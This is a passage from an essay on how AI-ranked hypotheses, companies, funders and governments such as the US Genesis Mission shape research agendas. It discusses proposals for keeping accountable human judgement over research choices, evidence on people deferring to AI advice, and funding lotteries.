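The AI systems that scientists use are imperfect advisers built by companies or research groups. The philosopher Karl Popper imagined a machine that discovers laws from observations. In a passage quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, he wrote that its makers must give it "a framework determining what is relevant or interesting in its world". The institute applies this to the goals that engineers set when they train a model, and asks whose tool AI is, if it remains a tool, and whose ends it serves.

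In many cases, we can say fairly specifically who decides. Google's engineers wrote the AI co-scientist's default criteria, FutureHouse's researchers wrote Robin's criteria for drugs, and OpenAI selected the problems for its mathematical model. Training data also tend to favour well-studied subjects, even if nobody intended that.

The owner of a closed model can also change it at any time. While revising a paper, Schulz's group found that they could no longer reproduce their own results with a commercial language model, probably because the company had altered it. They lost some work and now recommend open models. If a model were recommending research topics to a thousand laboratories, a similar update could shift what all of them studied, and any one laboratory would struggle to notice.

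Jeannot compares the owners of AI infrastructure to the factory owners of the industrial revolution, who decided what their factories would produce. He expects political and industrial priorities to shape research in the same way, and worries that poorer institutions will supply results to systems they can't use. Heidari and Mohseni argue more mildly that if science depends on a few companies, those companies' design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. Neither source documents a company that deliberately pushed scientists towards a topic. But companies could influence what scientists study without intending to, since scientists often take up questions that have become easy to pursue.

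### Funders

Funders had this kind of influence long before AI. King recalls that British research councils used to choose the most exciting science, but became more conservative after the financial crisis and looked for near-term economic benefits. His own work on automated science went without funding for years. At one point, applicants had to explain over two pages how their research would make Britain richer or healthier. King wonders what Alan Turing would have written there about the logic problem that led him to the idea of the universal computer.

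AI could make such preferences more consistent, which is not always an improvement. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, has piloted software trained on earlier grant decisions to flag biomedical proposals that seem unlikely to win funding. People check the flagged proposals before rejecting any. This could save reviewers a lot of work. But if past panels undervalued a topic, software trained on their decisions will probably undervalue it too. The human check helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the software.

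### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission in the United States is probably the largest attempt to organise AI-driven science around a government's priorities, and Jeannot calls it the most ambitious so far. Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he compares it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The mission's stated goals are to speed up discovery, strengthen national security, secure "energy dominance", make workers more productive and get more from public spending on research.

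The Department of Energy is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers with federal scientific data. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the platform will produce scientific foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and will power robotic laboratories. AI agents will test hypotheses and explore possible designs. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports in its science policy news that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the project, and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. Gil has promised "an engine for discovery that doubles R&D productivity" (Rigzone's *Trump Issues EO to Launch DOE Led Genesis Mission*).

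The order also sets out how officials choose the problems. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges of national importance, covering priority areas that include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. The science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. Participating agencies are to use the platform for research that fits the final list, as far as their budgets allow. The secretary updates the list every year to reflect progress, new national needs and "alignment with my Administration's research and development priorities".

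The order lets universities and companies join as partners and includes detailed provisions on security and intellectual property for them. It gives neither the partners nor the public a formal role in choosing the challenges, although officials may ask for advice.

Polanyi would have disliked a list drawn up by officials, and this one has more force than the Royal Society's did because it comes with computing, data and robots. But its twenty challenges are broad enough to leave scientists plenty of room to choose their own questions. A chemist whose problem isn't on the list can still work on it, though she may have to compete without the platform against colleagues who have it.

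The process is also some way from Kitcher's ideal. Americans have some influence over the list because they elect the president, but that one vote every four years also covers taxes, immigration and war. Those who choose the challenges are at least human, identifiable and answerable to an elected government, but keeping the decision away from machines doesn't by itself give the public much of a voice.

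AI may still influence the list indirectly. A challenge qualifies only if the energy secretary thinks the mission has the potential to address it, so important problems that have little data, or that robots can't work on, start at a disadvantage. The yearly review could increase that disadvantage if officials respond to rapid progress on problems that suit the platform by choosing more like them.

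## What could keep human judgement over the agenda?

A rule that people must decide is hard to check, because a researcher can sign off on a list of experiments that a program ranked, and nobody else can tell whether she thought about it.

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. Scientists may delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean must stay with people who are accountable for them.

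They divide these judgements between two groups. The public institutions and communities that research affects have authority over its goals and priorities, much as in Kitcher's well-ordered science. Researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations, and answer to other scientists for them. Choices of method can also involve value judgements, so the two groups sometimes have to decide together.

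### Someone who answers for the question

The test leads to a fairly simple rule for choosing questions. AI may suggest any number of questions and hypotheses, but a named researcher must be accountable for each one that a group pursues. She must endorse it for reasons she can state, and she needs real authority to reject the system's proposals.

The rule doesn't depend on who had the idea. Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can observe whether a scientist chose a question or accepted the one at the top of a list. A ban on private use would also be hard to enforce, because people would have to give up a better tool when no one could catch them using it. But other people can check whether the scientist can defend the question without the tool, and universities and funders already do so in doctoral examinations, job talks and grant panels.

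Suppose two students propose the same project on a bacterial enzyme. One got the idea from a language model, but has since read the literature and knows which rival projects she is giving up. The other thought of it himself, but can't explain why it is worth three years of work. The rule favours the first student, which seems right.

A department could require a researcher to justify the choice of each research program, so that there is someone to question if it reaches a dead end. But a language model supplies reasons along with its list of hypotheses, and the researcher can simply repeat them at a meeting. Her colleagues would have to ask about things the model's summary leaves out, such as which project she would drop if the budget fell by half. A record of refusals would also help. If a laboratory has accepted 200 suggestions in a row, its authority to refuse may be only formal, although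 a very good system could also produce such a run.

To preserve the necessary skills, Heidari and Mohseni want early-career researchers to practise choosing questions and reading the core literature without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. Here they do want rules about how people work, because a supervisor can see what a student does. Students who follow such rules will probably publish less than rivals who don't, so the proposal depends on universities rewarding mentoring and judging people on a few chosen works instead of a long list.

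### Labels and emergencies

A named researcher can't do much about results that arrive faster than anyone can study them. Heidari and Mohseni propose labelling these results. A paper that reports a result found by AI would state whether any person can explain why it holds, and later papers that rely on an unexplained result would say so. Funders would pay people to explain the unexplained results, starting with those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse and those that many other results depend on.

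These labels are easier to check than statements about how authors used AI. If authors claim to understand a result, a colleague can ask them to explain it, but nobody can check their claim that they used a chatbot only for grammar. Authors will still be tempted to choose the more flattering label, and nobody questions most papers closely.

The labels also cover only results. A reader would learn that a hypothesis was right and that nobody knows why, but not which 40 hypotheses the laboratory passed over. Publishing the system's ranked list with the paper would provide this information with almost no extra work, though rivals could then use the other hypotheses on the list.

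The framework makes one exception, which covers research but not the use of treatments that nobody can yet explain. In an epidemic, for example, scientists might leave the experiments and their interpretation to an AI system because it could find a vaccine months sooner, though people would still choose the goals. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agree to it democratically, the scientists disclose it, and explaining the results later is a priority.

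The emergency exception could become permanent, because none of the four conditions sets an end date. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, for example, so cancer researchers could claim exceptional stakes indefinitely. The exception would be harder to abuse if it expired after a fixed period unless the representatives voted to renew it.

### How easily people defer

A right to refuse is useful only if people sometimes exercise it, and experiments with doctors are discouraging. In a 2023 study that Heidari and Mohseni cite, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of them wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about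 20% right and the most experienced group about 46%.

Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors who had taken such training. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the advice on three cases contained planted errors. That half scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial had no group without advice, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping.

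Choosing a project is more like the task in a 2024 field experiment by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition for health innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons. Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the reasons may have been good. But it is a problem for a rule that relies on stated reasons, because the reasons themselves make people more likely to agree with the AI.

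No comparable experiment seems to have studied scientists choosing their own next project. Scientists have more time and more at stake than people who screen entries for a competition, and the researchers in Gautam and Choi's study were fairly wary of AI tools. However, many of those researchers had started their doctorates before such tools were common and had learned to work without them, so students who have always had a chatbot may be less wary.

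### Writing one's own list first

Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to interpret their results themselves before asking AI for other interpretations. A laboratory could do the same with hypotheses by writing its own list before looking at the AI system's.

The most relevant evidence is a 2025 experiment by Peinuan Qin and colleagues, in which 60 people developed ideas for a writing task. Those who used a language model from the start had fewer original ideas than those who first worked alone. The study is small and about writing, but it tests the effect of thinking before asking a model.

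Studies of diagnosis are less encouraging. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Selin Everett and colleagues tested whether it mattered who gave an opinion first. Clinicians who saw the AI system's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, not a significant difference. Both groups did better than clinicians with only conventional resources, who averaged 75%.

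For a diagnosis, then, the order may matter little. The case for writing a list first is stronger when people choose research questions, because a field benefits from variety and there is no correct answer to check their choices against. The list also records what people would have considered without the system, which is why the randomised trial of recommenders would begin with written plans. A scientist could defeat the purpose by listing ideas she doesn't intend to use, but this is less likely if the laboratory reserves some of its budget for ideas on the list.

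### Several systems, and some money for the rest

The field could still become narrower if every laboratory took these precautions but all the lists came from the same model. One remedy is to consult several independent systems, since different models can lead to different choices. When researchers searched for new antibiotics, four of the five alternative models ranked halicin far too low for it to be tested.

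But systems from different companies aren't necessarily independent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A laboratory that uses three chatbots may therefore get much the same answer from all of them. A model trained on different data, such as the random crystal experiments, would be a better source for a second opinion than another company's chatbot.

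Funders could also reserve money for questions that no system ranks highly. This would help prevent the loss of good projects, which Khosrowi calls foreclosure. Heidari and Mohseni ask funders more generally to manage their grants to keep a wide range of questions open. The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity, already does something similar for ideas that divide its reviewers. In one of its programmes, reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and each reviewer can put forward one proposal even if the others dislike it.

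A reserve for low-ranked ideas needs people who can tell a neglected question from a bad one, because most of these ideas probably deserve their rank. Most of the unmatched proposals in *IdeaTaste* seemed to. Applicants could also rewrite a fashionable project until the systems ranked it low, so reviewers would have to assess the substance of a proposal as well as its score.

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the best directly, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of grant since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate proposals of similar quality. The method suits cases where a ranking would look more precise than it is. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported that 43 reviewers who scored 25 successful American grant proposals showed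 practically no agreement about the same proposal.

That study is a good argument against fine rankings, but it doesn't show that a lottery leads to better or more varied science. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support for lotteries, citing simulations in which randomly chosen experiments beat those selected by automated, theory-driven methods. Such methods can go wrong when the model behind them is mistaken, although scientists have used them successfully in several fields. A lottery would change very little if an AI system had already removed the unusual proposals.

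### New data and public models

Hao and colleagues, who found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics, want scientists to collect more data in neglected areas. According to the University of Chicago, they call for AI systems that help scientists "gather new types of data from previously inaccessible domains" instead of only analysing existing data. This would directly address one cause of the narrowing, and AlphaFold shows what decades of good data can make possible.

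Collecting data is also slow and expensive, and more of it probably wouldn't remove the whole difference, because Hao and colleagues found one even among topics with equally rich data. Funders might also pay for whatever data existing instruments collect most cheaply. For example, another million satellite images of well-mapped farmland would be new data but would do little for a neglected subject.

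Publicly governed models address the influence of the companies that build the AI tools. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that funders support such models, or at least open ones, so that whoever shapes the choice of research questions is accountable to scientists.

The main obstacle is a lack of computing power. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor note in *Responsible AI for Research* that even in rich countries, often only the most powerful companies and a handful of prestigious institutions have enough to develop large models. Many poorer countries have no public cloud computing suited to AI.

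The European Commission launched a scheme in October 2026 that widens access to AI tools without changing who owns the models. Companies and foundations pledge resources such as advanced models, computing capacity and data to researchers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the publisher Elsevier. Participants must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. The scheme could help laboratories that can't afford such tools, but wider access also spreads a company's influence if that company still decides what its model rewards.

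Public ownership wouldn't be enough either. A government could train a model to favour its own priorities, and scientists might find it just as hard to see what the model leaves out. Scientists and the public would also need a say in the criteria for ranking hypotheses and a way to challenge them.

### What official guidance covers

The fullest official advice in Europe is the European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which reached their fourth version in October. Their four principles are that researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool for a task, that they and their institutions remain accountable, that confidentiality is non-negotiable, and that people should disclose their use of AI. Only the first comes close to the choice of research questions, and it covers whether to use AI, not who should decide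 what to study.

The European Commission's news announcement *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026) reports that the latest version of the guidelines adds guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and the evaluation of proposals. It still describes integrity principles such as accountability and transparency as the main reference. Heidari and Mohseni say much the same of existing guidance in general. They write that where it covers research stage by stage, it mostly helps people record where they used AI rather than decide where they should use it.

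The European Research Council, which funds research across the European Union, has stricter rules for the people who choose between proposals. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to delegate their assessment. They may not ask an AI system to judge a proposal's merit, method or novelty, or use an AI summary to avoid reading the whole text. This applies even if the system runs on the reviewer's own computer and no information leaks. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language and to search for information on the proposal's topic.

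These rules protect a choice that shapes the research agenda, and they contrast with the "la Caixa" Foundation's pilot of screening software. But nobody can see what a reviewer does at home, and permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart. A reviewer who asks a chatbot about the most promising approaches to a disease is looking for information on a topic, yet the answer may well affect how she scores the proposal. The rules also apply only to reviewers, so a panel could read every word and choose without AI help among twenty proposals that all came from the same model.

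Heidari and Mohseni's proposed AI-use plan would help keep human judgement over the agenda. Applicants would tell the funder which stages of their research will involve AI and how they will continue to understand and control the work. Many would no doubt ask a chatbot to write the plan, so a panel would learn more by asking applicants to name an AI suggestion they had rejected and explain why.

### Twenty tests for a thousand candidates

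The earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 AI-ranked compounds and money for 20 tests shows what a laboratory would give up by adopting some of these measures. Ten of the top 20 compounds would work, as would 30 of the other 980. Before anyone opens the ranking, the group's leader writes down what the laboratory wants from a compound, and its chemists list the ones they would test. The laboratory then divides the tests between four sources. The success rates are guesses, except for the rate for the system's top choices and the roughly 3% for a random draw.

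| Tests | Source of the compounds | Assumed success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Top of the system's ranking | 50% | 6.0 |
| 3 | A second system, from compounds that the first ranked low | 30% | 0.9 |
| 3 | The chemists' own list | 20% | 0.6 |
| 2 | Random draw from the rest | 3% | 0.1 |

The laboratory would find between seven and eight working compounds instead of ten. If patients need any effective drug quickly, that loss is too great, and the leader should test the top 20 and say why. But suppose the compounds are antibiotics and most of the highest-ranked ones are closely related. Bacteria that become resistant to one might then resist the others too, so a single success from a different chemical family could be worth more than three extra successes from the same one. The ranking can't settle this unless someone has told the system how much variety is worth, and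 a named researcher should be able to explain the decision.

The two random tests would give this laboratory only about a 6% chance of finding a good compound, and would tell its chemists almost nothing about what the system misses. But if 50 laboratories that use the same system on similar libraries each ran two random tests and shared the results, the 100 tests would probably find about three good compounds, enough for a rough estimate of how many the system overlooks. A funder could pay for these tests from its reserve, so that no laboratory has to give up its own chances of finding a good compound to help the others.

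The leader should also look at the choices people made before the system ranked anything. Someone decided which 1,000 compounds to include, and a better ranking can't bring back the ones left out. Musslick and colleagues describe this as a general limit of automated experimental design. Such design searches a set of options people have already defined, but a new direction often requires an experiment outside that set.

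If the 1,000 candidates were research questions and the 20 tests were doctoral projects, there would be no measured success rate for the top of the list, so it would be hard to justify giving the system 12 of the 20 places. Supervisors and students could reasonably fill most of the places from their own lists and use the system's list to look for questions they had missed.
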